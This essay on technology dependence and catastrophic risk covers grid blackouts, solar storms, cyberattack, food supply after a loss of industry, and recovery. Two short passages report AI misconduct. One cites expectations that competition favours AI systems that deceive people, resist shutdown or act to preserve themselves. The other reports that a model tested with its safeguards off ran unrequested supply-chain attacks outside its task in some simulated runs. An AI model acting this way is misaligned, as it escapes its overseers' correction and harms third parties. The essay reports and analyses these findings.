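| Kulveit and colleagues | Influence, because nobody needs their work | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on enfeeblement | Knowledge and skill | No, but they expect competition to favor systems that deceive people and resist shutdown |
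| Kasirzadeh, accumulative path | The ability to recover from a shock | No |
| Kasirzadeh, decisive path | Everything, in one event | Yes |
| Mercatus Center | Independence | Not for the dependence, but yes for an AI that acts to preserve itself |

(Kulveit and colleagues do write of "misaligned" economies and states, but they mean ones that no longer give people what they want. Every AI system in such an economy could be doing exactly what its owner asked.)

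So if developers solved the problem of unintended goals, three of the five dangers in the table would remain, along with part of the last. Some of the protection would have to come from outside the AI companies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems together. It concludes that much of the effort would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

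### Old skills, spare providers and better grids

People have been losing skills to machines for centuries, usually without regret. Few drivers, for example, can harness a horse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that people working with AI are often more capable than before. The evidence that they become less capable without it consists of the disputed colonoscopy study, experience from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. The paper contrasts this evidence with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

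Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which sum to do, whereas AI may increasingly do both. This is a reasonable argument about future systems, but the studies so far show nothing like helplessness. For example, a doctor who finds adenomas in 22% of patients instead of 28% can still do a colonoscopy.

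Losing a skill is harmless only while the machine that replaces it works. When the computers failed at Beth Israel hospital in 2002, the staff could return to paper because some of them remembered how. An institution could keep that ability fairly cheaply by practicing without AI for a few days each year. Deskilling is therefore largely avoidable, though firms under pressure to cut costs may not pay for the practice.

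Users can also switch to another provider, as they could when Fable 5 disappeared. This works when a single model is lost, but it may not work when a large provider on which whole industries depend fails, because the others may not have enough capacity for its customers. Suppose three equally large providers each use 80% of their computing capacity. If one fails, the other two can take only half of its customers. To take them all, they would normally have to leave a third of their capacity idle, which costs money. Switching is also harder for a system that runs a city's water pumps than for one that drafts letters, because engineers would have to test the replacement first. Switching does not help if the rival models share the fault.

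AI might also make infrastructure more reliable. It can search for security holes before attackers find them, which is one reason organizations involved in critical infrastructure have access to Mythos 5. Better monitoring can also help grid operators stop a blackout from spreading, as communication links did in most versions of the Polish grid model. This may well be the strongest objection, because if AI prevented more long failures than it caused, relying on it would reduce the overall danger from technology dependence.

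Even if failures became rarer, they could become so much worse that they did more harm overall, as Manheim fears. Nobody knows whether AI would have that effect. It depends largely on whether operators keep the staff and manual controls they had before, and they don't have to give these up to use AI to find faults.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both assume in their longer-term predictions that AI will keep improving without interruption. A war, a shortage of computer chips or a change in the law could stop it. This criticism is more damaging to Kulveit's account, which requires AI that can replace people in almost every kind of work. The attack on the power grids that Kasirzadeh describes could happen with much less capable AI, and so could the failure of a model that many services already shared.

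People might also notice the danger and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because companies that profit from AI can use the profits to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did. The Fable 5 order is a small piece of evidence to the contrary. A government ordered one of the world's leading AI companies to take a product off the market three days after its launch, over the company's objections and because of a weakness the company considered minor. But a government might not dare to withdraw a system that had run its power grid for ten years.

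### What this view requires to be true

Reliance on AI would leave people unable to switch it off only if they depended on it for essentials such as water, power, food and money, and had let the alternatives disappear. The evidence on skills comes from medicine, programming and puzzles, and none of it shows that a city would lose its water if an AI model stopped working. A country that kept trained staff, manual controls and several truly different AI systems could use AI everywhere and still be able to switch it off.

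Gradual disempowerment in particular requires AI good enough to replace people in nearly all work, and competition strong enough that almost everyone who holds back from using it loses out. People's loss of influence must also be irreversible. Otherwise it would be a serious political problem but not an existential catastrophe.

Finally, the overlap between the two risks must be large. A solar storm could damage a power grid whether or not AI ran it, and a misaligned system able to design a deadly enough virus could cause a catastrophe even if nobody depended on it. Those parts of each risk can still be ranked separately, but the danger from systems that people need too much to switch off can't be. For those systems, the same spending on trained staff and manual controls would reduce both risks.

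## How likely is a long failure of essential systems?

The earlier examples used an invented 10% chance per century that a solar storm would cut off power for months. We can't get the real figure from history, because no whole continent has ever lost electricity for that long. But shorter failures happen every year, and they give some idea of how large systems break, how long repairs take, and what would have to go differently for a failure to last months.

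### Recent failures and how long they lasted

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand, which took days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

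Power failures usually cover a smaller area. *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025*, from the trade magazine *POWER*, describes a blackout in Chile that began while staff were troubleshooting at a substation. A communication channel failed, and protective equipment wrongly cut the main line between the Atacama Desert and Santiago. Within seconds the national grid split in two, and neither half could keep running.

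| Failure | What went wrong | Reach | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty software update | 8.5 million computers worldwide | Days for many machines |
| Ireland, January 2025 | Storm broke about 3,000 poles | 768,000 homes, farms and businesses | More than a week for the last 39,000 |
| Chile, February 2025 | Protective equipment cut a main line | About 19 million people | 90% of customers within 24 hours |
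| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage rose out of control | Both mainland grids | 12 to 16 hours |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Fault in an automated internet address system | Online services that relied on its Virginia data centers | About 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized configuration file | Websites that used its network | About 6 hours |
| Cuba, August 2026 | Collapse of a grid short of fuel and parts | The whole island | 36 hours |

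The size of a blackout is a poor guide to how long it lasts. About 620 million people in India lost power in July 2012, and the failure lasted two days. A blackout in Ireland was far smaller but took longer to fix, because crews had to rebuild about 900 kilometers of power line. Water treatment plants serving 217,000 households also stopped.

Puerto Rico is the main recent exception to the pattern of quick recovery. Hurricane Maria wrecked much of the island's grid in September 2017, and crews took about 11 months to reconnect the last homes. So a modern grid can stay down for months if enough of it needs rebuilding. But Puerto Rico had help from the US mainland, where factories, ports and power stations were all working.

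### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the most severe on the European grid in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, an official page from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. It is also the best documented, because a panel of 49 experts investigated it for ten months.

Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits. Voltage is roughly the pressure that drives current through the wires. Generators can help lower it by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. If a generator doing this disconnects, the voltage rises. If it rises too far, protective switches disconnect other generators to prevent damage, and the voltage rises further.

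According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), plants producing 355 megawatts near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed after one more second by 928 megawatts in several provinces. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. The trade publication Digital Substation times the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the loss near Granada.

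That morning the grid had passed the usual safety check, which tests whether it could lose any single component and keep running. But many of its generators had the same weaknesses. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants did not absorb as much as they should have. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators began to disconnect. Other available equipment could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch it on by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected when the cascade began.

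The automatic defenses could not stop the collapse either. They disconnect customers when there is too little power, but the main problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

This is close to what Manheim fears, since a new kind of failure blacked out two countries in less time than a person would need to understand it. He could also point to the protective switches, some of which disconnected plants that the rules required to stay connected. But the links to France opened automatically, the damage stopped near the border, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

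Those links then helped with the recovery. Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout operators begin with a few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants. This is called a black start. Each of these stations supplies a small "island" of the grid, which operators then join to the others while keeping supply and demand balanced. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, describe a restart that relied on hydroelectric plants and on power from France and Morocco.

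During the restart, some stations that were supposed to start on their own failed to do so, and some operators had trouble reaching each other, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports. Even so, Spain had eight electrical islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00. At least eight people may have died from causes such as candle fires and generator fumes.

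### Cuba's long shortage

Cuba is the closest current example of a whole country without dependable electricity for months. Many of its power stations date from the 1960s and 1970s, and a US oil blockade has restricted fuel and spare parts since January 2026. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* reported at least six nationwide collapses by 18 September. The Spanish news agency EFE had counted eight by 16 October, according to Infobae's *El incendio en una central termoeléctrica de Cuba* (2026). After a fire at one plant that day, the utility expected to cut off three-quarters of demand at the evening peak.

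Engineers have restarted the grid each time. They needed just over 24 hours in July, according to Jamaica Observer's *Cuba restores its electrical grid after blackout* (2026), and 36 hours in August. But restarting the worn-out grid does not end the power shortage. On 30 November, the utility had to cut power to some customers in every hour of the day, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026).

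Cuba is a useful example of how a long failure might look, but a poor guide to the chance of a similar shortage elsewhere, because richer countries have better equipment and more money for fuel. A damaged grid might still supply each district for a few hours a day, enough to fill water tanks and charge phones. But Cuba can still trade with places that have power, and in September it bought 343,000 barrels of fuel from the United States despite the blockade. If industry had failed everywhere, no country could sell it fuel or parts.

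Other grids also collapse repeatedly without staying down. Nairametrics' *National grid collapses again, plunges Nigeria into nationwide blackout* (2026) reported that the grid's output fell to zero on 27 January 2026, for the second time in a week. Some areas had power again by the time the article appeared.

### What could turn days into months

The Iberian grid came back in hours because the blackout left most of its equipment intact. A much longer failure would probably require the destruction of parts that are slow to replace, and large transformers are the main concern. They raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again for local use. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and their weight makes them hard to move.

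The wait for a new transformer can range from months to years, according to Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*. Walter (2026), in *Blackouts Reveal How Fragile Society Really Is*, puts the average US wait in 2025 at about 128 weeks for a standard power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Fitzgerald (2026), in *What if America Went Completely Dark?*, recommends a New York Times Magazine article on the danger that a blackout could last years if enough of America's aging transformers failed.

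A blackout could end before every lost transformer is replaced, however. Suppose a region lost 300 large transformers and had 60 spares, and factories elsewhere could send ten more each month. Replacing all 300 would take two years. But engineers would install the first ones where they could supply the most people, and could ration electricity until the rest arrived. A government could also redirect transformers meant for new factories or data centers to places with no power.

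Some damaged transformers can also be repaired on site. In 2013, gunfire disabled 17 transformers at a California substation that supplied Silicon Valley. Repairs and improvements cost about $100 million and took around a month.

The outlook would be much worse if the factories that make transformers also lost power. In the example, deliveries would fall from ten a month to none, and the region would have only its 60 spares. A failure confined to one continent is therefore different in kind from a global one, because other continents can still supply parts.

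A restart would also be harder over a larger area. Spain had working grids to the north and south. If all of Europe had lost power, operators would have needed to rely more on their own black-start stations, some of which did not start even in Spain. The investigators recommend more testing, a cheap precaution that Digital Substation says should happen at least every three years.

In November 2025, more than 370 organizations took part in GridEx, a North American power industry exercise that simulated a combined cyber and physical attack by a hostile state. Walter (2026) points out in *Nine Days From The Dark* that the exercise tested how people would respond and did not establish how long restoration would take. He also quotes the chief engineer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, as calling a cascading national collapse "unlikely".

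### Solar storms

A severe solar storm could damage many transformers on the same day, because it drives unwanted currents through long power lines. The usual comparison is the Carrington event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines and produced northern lights as far south as Cuba. A storm of similar size narrowly missed Earth in 2012.

Published estimates of how often such storms happen differ by a factor of at least 30. Denkenberger and colleagues cite one estimate of about 0.033% per year, or once in 3,000 years, and another that puts the average gap at less than a century, or more than 1% per year. They also cite an estimate of 0.1% per year for a superflare (a solar eruption) 20 times as powerful as the 1859 event. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.033% estimate, since smaller eruptions should be more common than larger ones.

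More recent work on superflares has not settled the matter. In 2024, Valeriy Vasilyev and colleagues reported in *Science* that Sun-like stars produce them about once a century. At that rate, the Sun would have produced about 20 in the past 2,000 years. But Denkenberger and colleagues cite evidence of only two solar storms in that period that were much stronger than the 1859 event. The Sun may be calmer than the stars in the study, or many of its superflares may have missed the Earth.

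The calculation for the earlier 100-part system also converts an annual rate into a chance per century, with years in place of parts. If the rate stays at 0.1% and each year is independent, the chance of 100 years without the event is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one event is about 9.5%.

| Event | Published annual rate | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Storm like that of 1859, low estimate | 0.033% | 3% |
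| Superflare 20 times as powerful | 0.1% | 10% |
| Storm like that of 1859, high estimate | More than 1% | More than 63% |

These are the chances of the storm, not of a blackout lasting months. Denkenberger and colleagues think a storm like that of 1859 could disable electricity at high latitudes, perhaps about 10% of the world's supply. In a 2018 talk, Denkenberger gave Alaska and the Nordic and Baltic countries as examples of places at risk. The rest of the world could send help. Operators might also have several days' warning of an extreme storm, and so have time to protect their equipment.

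Suppose the storm has a 1% chance of happening each year, but only one storm in 20 destroys enough transformers to black out a large region for months. The chance of a long blackout is then 0.05% per year, or about 5% per century. An analyst who assumed that every storm caused a long blackout would get 63% per century. Nobody knows whether one in 20 is right, and the estimate depends on it as much as on the frequency of the storms.

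### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

A nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. In July 1962, the United States tested a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific, and streetlights failed in Hawaii, some 1,500 kilometers away. A single weapon could disable the grid over part of a continent. Denkenberger and colleagues think disrupting electricity globally would take several weapons detonated around the world.

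They know of no estimate for several pulses at once. The nearest figure they cite is an average chance of 1.7% per year, from a model of full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of such a war within a century would be about 82%. The two countries have avoided one since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. At 1.7% per year, the chance of getting through those 77 years without one would be about 27%, so the record makes the estimate look somewhat high but does not rule it out.

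A pulse attack could also happen without a full-scale war. A weak country with one or two weapons might use them this way against a much stronger enemy, so more pairs of countries could be involved. But if the pulse came as part of a nuclear war, many of the deaths would come from burned cities and ruined harvests, so counting the whole 1.7% as a risk from technology dependence would be the double counting described earlier.

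### Cyberattack

A cyberattack could in principle hit power grids on several continents. Denkenberger and colleagues note that a computer virus appears to have caused a power cut in Ukraine and that the Stuxnet worm physically destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear program. They know of no estimate of the chance of a coordinated attack that would stop industry across a region or the world.

An attack is difficult because there are many separate systems to shut down. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of shutting down any one of ten grids. If the grids have nothing in common, the chance of shutting down all ten is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If they all use the same controller with the same flaw, the chance could be close to 30%. To keep the grids down for months, the attacker would also need to destroy equipment or defeat every attempt at repair, because a power station that software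 has merely switched off can be restarted.

AI may make some of this easier. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models were doing better on its cyber tasks than the trend since 2024 would have predicted. In February of that year, OpenAI classed a new model as "High" in cyber risk for the first time. On 1 September, it gave GPT-6 Astra the next rating up, "Critical". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

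The Institute also tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, reaching them through their software suppliers. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. Such an attack on a supplier could lead to a common-cause failure among its customers.

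All of those attacks took place in simulation, which can leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. A simulated network may have no staff who notice something odd and disconnect a machine, and an attacker who fails can try again. In a real attack on many grids, the first failure might alert the operators of the others. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into a real company's systems, but that company did not run water or electrical equipment. Neither the simulations nor the break-in establishes that an AI system could keep a continent's electricity off for a week, let alone for months.

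Defenders can use the same abilities, and they have the advantage of being able to examine their own systems before an attack, with the plans in front of them. But they also have to fix the flaws they find. An online service may be able to install a fix within hours, while a power station may have to wait until it can safely shut down. AI could therefore make well-maintained systems safer while leaving old industrial equipment more exposed, at least for a few years. This makes past frequencies a poor guide to the current risk of cyberattack, though they remain useful for solar storms.

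### Too few people to run the grid

A pandemic could shut down the grid without damaging any transformers if it kept enough maintenance workers away from work. In a scenario that Denkenberger and colleagues describe, illness, fear, quarantine and death reduce staff over several weeks. Crews can no longer repair storm damage quickly, and small blackouts accumulate. Eventually supply and demand become so unbalanced that power stations shut down automatically, and there are too few workers to restart them. Phones, water and fuel production then fail, and without them nobody can deliver the parts needed for repairs.

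Every step in this scenario is plausible, but people could interrupt it at many points. Governments could send soldiers to fill vacant posts, and utilities could postpone routine work and keep their remaining staff for emergencies. COVID-19 killed millions of people without causing a long, widespread power failure. The scenario therefore requires a much deadlier disease, perhaps one so dangerous that people would be right to stay at home even if their absence stopped the grid. Denkenberger and colleagues know of no published estimate for a pandemic that could halt industry, so they had to supply their own probabilities for the combined danger in their cost model. The average probability of a near-total global loss is 0.3% per year in one version of the model and 0.09% in the other.

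### Is the danger growing?

The lack of any long global failure so far suggests that the annual risk is not high, but it does not show how low the risk is. If the annual chance had been 3% throughout the past century, the world would have had only about a 5% chance of avoiding such a failure, so a rate that high is unlikely. At 0.3% per year, the chance of avoiding one would have been 74%, and at 0.03% it would have been 97%. Those chances are too close for a century of experience to distinguish the two rates, although one is ten times the other.

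Ordinary outages can get worse without any change in the chance that a whole continent loses power. In a survey by the research company J.D. Power, cited by POWER, the average length of US customers' longest outage rose from 8.1 hours in 2022 to 12.8 hours by mid-2025. That is a large increase, but it is limited evidence that grids are getting weaker, because three years is a short period and extreme weather caused nearly half of the outages. The survey also mostly captures local damage, such as fallen trees and broken poles near people's homes.

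Grid operations show more direct signs of strain. In February 2025, about 40 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power at once after a high-voltage line failed. Within seconds, the grid lost demand equal to that of more than a million homes. Walter reports that by May 2026 similar incidents had led NERC to issue its highest-level alert. He also cites NERC's finding that 13 of 23 areas face an elevated or high risk of supply shortages within five years, though the consulting firm Grid Strategies considers this too pessimistic because it leaves out power stations that already have agreements to connect.

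The weaknesses behind the Iberian blackout also exist outside Spain. High voltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia too, according to a report covered by Balkan Green Energy News. In North America, NERC found that two-thirds of the owners it examined had settings that could make solar plants, wind farms or batteries disconnect during a disturbance. This suggests that engineers in different countries can overlook the same design problem. Sharing that problem would not make their grids fail on the same day, because each would need its own disturbance.

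These signs support part of Manheim's argument, since grids are changing quickly and some failures still come as a surprise. But they don't support the part that matters most for a catastrophe, which is that failures are becoming harder to recover from. Spain, Portugal and Chile restored power to nearly all their customers within a day, and the Iberian investigators think existing technology can fix the problems they found. If Manheim is right about complexity overhang, the Iberian blackout may have made Europe safer by exposing a weakness while the grid could still recover.

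A series of failures in which essential equipment took longer and longer to replace would be better evidence of growing danger. The long waits for transformers are a reason to watch for this, because repairs after a severe storm or attack would now take longer, even if neither has become more likely.

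## How many would die, and would civilization recover?

If industry failed worldwide for months, hunger would probably kill more people than anything else. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger et al., 2016) concludes that nearly everyone could still get water, shelter, health care and transport in the short and medium term. But 1% of humanity is 80 million people, so a great many could die even if nearly everyone had these things. People who need dialysis, like the grandmother in Lancaster, would be among the first to die.

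### From the first week to the second harvest

Most cities would lose running water within days. Fuel would last longer, because tanks always hold a large stock of it. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models harvests in the first year after a worldwide failure, when farmers would still have some supplies, and in the second, when they would have none. It cites an estimate that the world's stocks include diesel equivalent to 147 million metric tons of oil. Farming uses about 111 million tons of oil products a year, so the diesel could run the world's tractors for a little over a year, but trucks, ships and hospital generators burn diesel too.

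Food would run out sooner. Moersdorf and colleagues put global reserves at four to seven months. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues estimate about four months, if people ate almost no meat and wasted little. Reserves might last until the next harvest if industry failed a few months before it, but not if industry failed just after a poor harvest.

By the next planting, fertilizer would be scarce. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farmers would have only the previous year's surplus, about 12% of what they normally use. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil estimates, according to National Geographic, that two-fifths of humanity, more than three billion people, are alive because of nitrogen fertilizer. Losing it wouldn't necessarily kill that many, because much of today's harvest becomes animal feed or fuel, or goes to waste, and people could eat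 some of that instead.

### How much farms would grow

Moersdorf and colleagues studied corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world into cells about 9 kilometers across at the equator and estimated how each crop's yield varies with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. In effect, they used farms that already do without these inputs to estimate what would happen to farms that lost them.

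Their model has this form:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is an input or a local condition, and each β is the size of its effect. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 40% and losing machinery cut it by 30%, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the original yield.

In the first year, tractors still run, but pumps that need electricity or diesel don't, and farmers have little fertilizer or pesticide. They slaughter most of their livestock for food but keep cattle to pull plows. In the second year, they have only the cattle for plowing and cattle manure for fertilizer.

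| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air. Their yields drop when the tractors stop.

Yields fall most on the most industrialized farms, by up to 75% in areas such as central Europe. In a separate study, Aino Ahvo and colleagues similarly found that shortages of farm inputs hit high-yielding areas hardest. *How could global food production break down?* (2023), a news report on that study, quotes one of the researchers suggesting that farmers at risk replace some synthetic fertilizer with local organic fertilizer.

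The true losses would probably be larger than the model predicts. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable data on seed, crop varieties or farmers' skills, and they assumed that some transport would keep working. Farmers whose tractors have just run out of fuel may lack the tools and skills of those who have always plowed with oxen. The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, a result the researchers attribute to possible problems with the data.

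Cole and colleagues assumed a bigger fall. They compared modern yields with historical ones, such as US wheat in 1860 and Japanese rice in 1870, and estimated that preindustrial farms produced about 60% less per hectare. They thought the real fall might be smaller, because farmers now understand fertilizers and pests much better, but used 60% to be cautious.

### Could the world still feed eight billion people?

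Denkenberger and colleagues put preindustrial yields at about 1.3 metric tons of dry food per hectare per year. Cole and colleagues, using figures from the CIA's World Factbook and another reference source, give the world's cultivated area as 17.25 million square kilometers, or 1.725 billion hectares. Together, these imply an annual harvest of:

1.3 × 1.725 billion ≈ 2.2 billion tons

A person who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day needs about 525 grams of dry grain, at roughly 4 kilocalories per gram. That is 192 kilograms a year, or about 1.5 billion tons for eight billion people. The harvest would therefore be almost 50% larger than the world needed.

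Waste could use up the whole surplus. The world loses about 35% of its food after harvest, and at that rate only about 1.46 billion tons would be left, slightly less than needed. Cole and colleagues think people could halve these losses by harvesting more carefully, drying food over fires and throwing less away. That would leave 1.85 billion tons, enough for about 9.7 billion people. Farmers would also have to switch some land from coffee or tobacco to food crops.

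Starting from today's harvest gives a less favorable estimate. Cole and colleagues estimate that the world produces about 3.8 billion tons of dry food a year. A 60% fall would leave 1.5 billion tons, with nothing to spare for waste. Even if losses were halved, this would feed only about 6.5 billion people. Cole and colleagues, however, conclude that preindustrial yields could meet 115% of human needs. Since reasonable assumptions give results both above and below 100%, it seems the world could grow roughly enough food but may not have a safe margin.

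Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, cites a much lower estimate, which suggests that subsistence farming could support at most three billion people, even if they were mostly vegetarian and farmed very well. If so, about five billion people would eventually die. But three billion people would eat only about 0.6 billion tons a year, roughly a quarter of the 2.2-billion-ton harvest, and lower yields alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The estimate would be more plausible if survivors had to abandon much of today's farmland, for example because they had too few tools or animals to work it.

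### Getting food to people

Even if the world as a whole had enough food, some continents would not. The table below combines the yield losses from Moersdorf and colleagues with estimates by Cole and colleagues of how much food each continent could eat and how much it has in storage. The yield losses are for the second year, except those for Africa and Asia, which are averages over both years.

| Continent | Fall in yields | Food per person without industry (kcal per day) | Months of stored food |
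|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 26% | 1,800 | 1.7 |
| Asia | 32% | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Europe | 44% | 1,300 | 6.9 |
| South America | 44% | 3,300 | 5.0 |
| North America | 48% | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| Oceania | 48% | 7,400 | 13.2 |

Whether a region goes hungry depends on more than the share of its crops it loses. North America could lose almost half its yields and still have more than twice the food it needed, because it has so much farmland per person. Africa would lose the smallest share but still fall short, and it has less than two months of food in storage. Asia, where most people live, would have only about 5% more food than it needed.

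Cole and colleagues propose moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America, on ships converted to use sails. They calculate that this is technically possible, but deliberately leave out economics and politics. If the 160 million had to leave Africa before its stored food ran out, ships would need to carry about 3 million people a day. Sending food to all 440 million instead would take about 84 million tons a year.

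They also suggest growing or finding more food locally, which might make these voyages unnecessary. People could catch fish from sailing boats, extract nutrients from leaves, and clear forest for crops by cutting a ring of bark from each tree and burning the trees once they dry out. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that many such methods are untested and that probably only thousands of people know about them. They propose a shortwave radio network for explaining the plan after phones and the internet fail.

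Seed could be another bottleneck. Most corn comes from hybrid seed that companies breed to perform well for a single year, and many farmers in industrial countries buy new seed instead of saving their own. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that there might not be enough traditional seed to plant all of today's cropland.

Potential draft animals seem plentiful by comparison. The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, while a typical preindustrial farm had one draft animal for every 7.4 hectares. But modern cattle are bred for meat and milk, and people would have to train them and make plows and harnesses. Hungry people would also have to avoid eating them during the first winter.

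That would require public order. Rodriguez writes that sociologists find people usually help each other after disasters, but that they can normally expect outside help. Nobody could expect it after a worldwide failure, so she expects armed groups to fight over what remained. Moersdorf and colleagues describe how governments might also ban food exports because they fear that others will do the same, leaving people hungry even when there is enough food.

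The same harvest could leave millions or billions dead, depending on how well food is distributed. The larger harvest could feed 9.7 billion people. If a quarter of the food never reached anyone who needed it, there would be enough for 7.2 billion, and almost 800 million people would go without. That is close to a tenth of humanity, the usual reference point for a global catastrophe. If half of the food were lost this way, about 3.2 billion people would go without. These figures are not forecasts of deaths, since people could share food or live on smaller rations for a time.

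### Why collapse is not extinction

A society can collapse while many of its members survive. In *Theories and Models*, Roman cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. Extinction requires everyone to die, so Arnscheidt and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of catastrophic risk from global collapse.

Rodriguez thinks the smallest self-sustaining population would be between 100 and 1,000 people, assuming a reasonable balance of men and women. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Even if 99.99% of humanity died, 800,000 people would be left, and she considers extinction within a generation fairly unlikely in that case. She thinks it would become more likely than not at some point between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

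One reason is that many people already know how to live without industry. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and that well over 50 million people would have the skills and resources to survive. Others could live on leftover supplies while they learned those skills, during what she calls a "grace period". She takes seriously the objection that surviving in an unfamiliar place is hard. The members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where the local Inuit knew how to hunt. But survivors of a global collapse would often be in places they knew, with matches, knives, plastic sheeting and books.

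Her other main reason is that survivors would be scattered. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 0.99^80, or about 45%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of that size would be so likely to die out.

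Independence matters as much here as it did for the pumps and their backups. If there were a 5% chance that a disease would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez recognizes that shared dangers would make extinction more likely than she calculated.

Her conclusions are also tentative. She says she spent only 5 to 10 hours on whether people could survive the loss of food, water and power in her mildest scenario. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, 80,000 Hours says she may have spent more time on this than anyone else, which suggests there is little research. Still, Denkenberger and colleagues also think a loss of industry would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, even though they want governments to take the risk much more seriously.

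### Could the survivors rebuild?

If survivors never rebuilt, a collapse could be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill considers this possibility in *What We Owe the Future*. In a video summary of his argument, A Happier World points out that if 99% of people died, the 80 million left would be about as many as lived in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, they would have libraries, tools and machines to copy, and some would be engineers or chemists. A loss of industry might leave far more than 80 million survivors, with most of their factories still standing.

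Past societies have often recovered, though sometimes very slowly. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima in 1945, but the city regained its former population within about a decade. Europe needed about two centuries to replace the people it lost to the Black Death. Rome did not return to its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years later.

None of these examples closely matches a worldwide loss of industry. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and Puerto Rico had help from the US mainland after its hurricane. Civilization continued elsewhere while Rome declined. The examples are good evidence that people try to rebuild and often succeed, but no recorded disaster has left every region without outside help.

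MacAskill's main worry about recovery is fuel. Britain began its industrial revolution with coal near the surface, but people have since burned much of the easily reached coal. A small population without modern mining equipment might find the rest very hard to extract. Denkenberger and colleagues share this concern, but note that landfills would contain useful minerals and that some machines can run on gas made from wood. Survivors might also be able to repair hydroelectric dams. Having less coal would probably slow recovery, but not necessarily prevent it.

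Denkenberger and colleagues give two other reasons why civilization might not recover. The climate may become less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, the period in which farming spread. People might also lose technical knowledge permanently. Books would preserve a lot, but much recent knowledge is on servers that nobody could read without electricity. Even with the books, survivors would need time and spare food to train specialists. They would also need families large enough for the population to grow, which isn't guaranteed.

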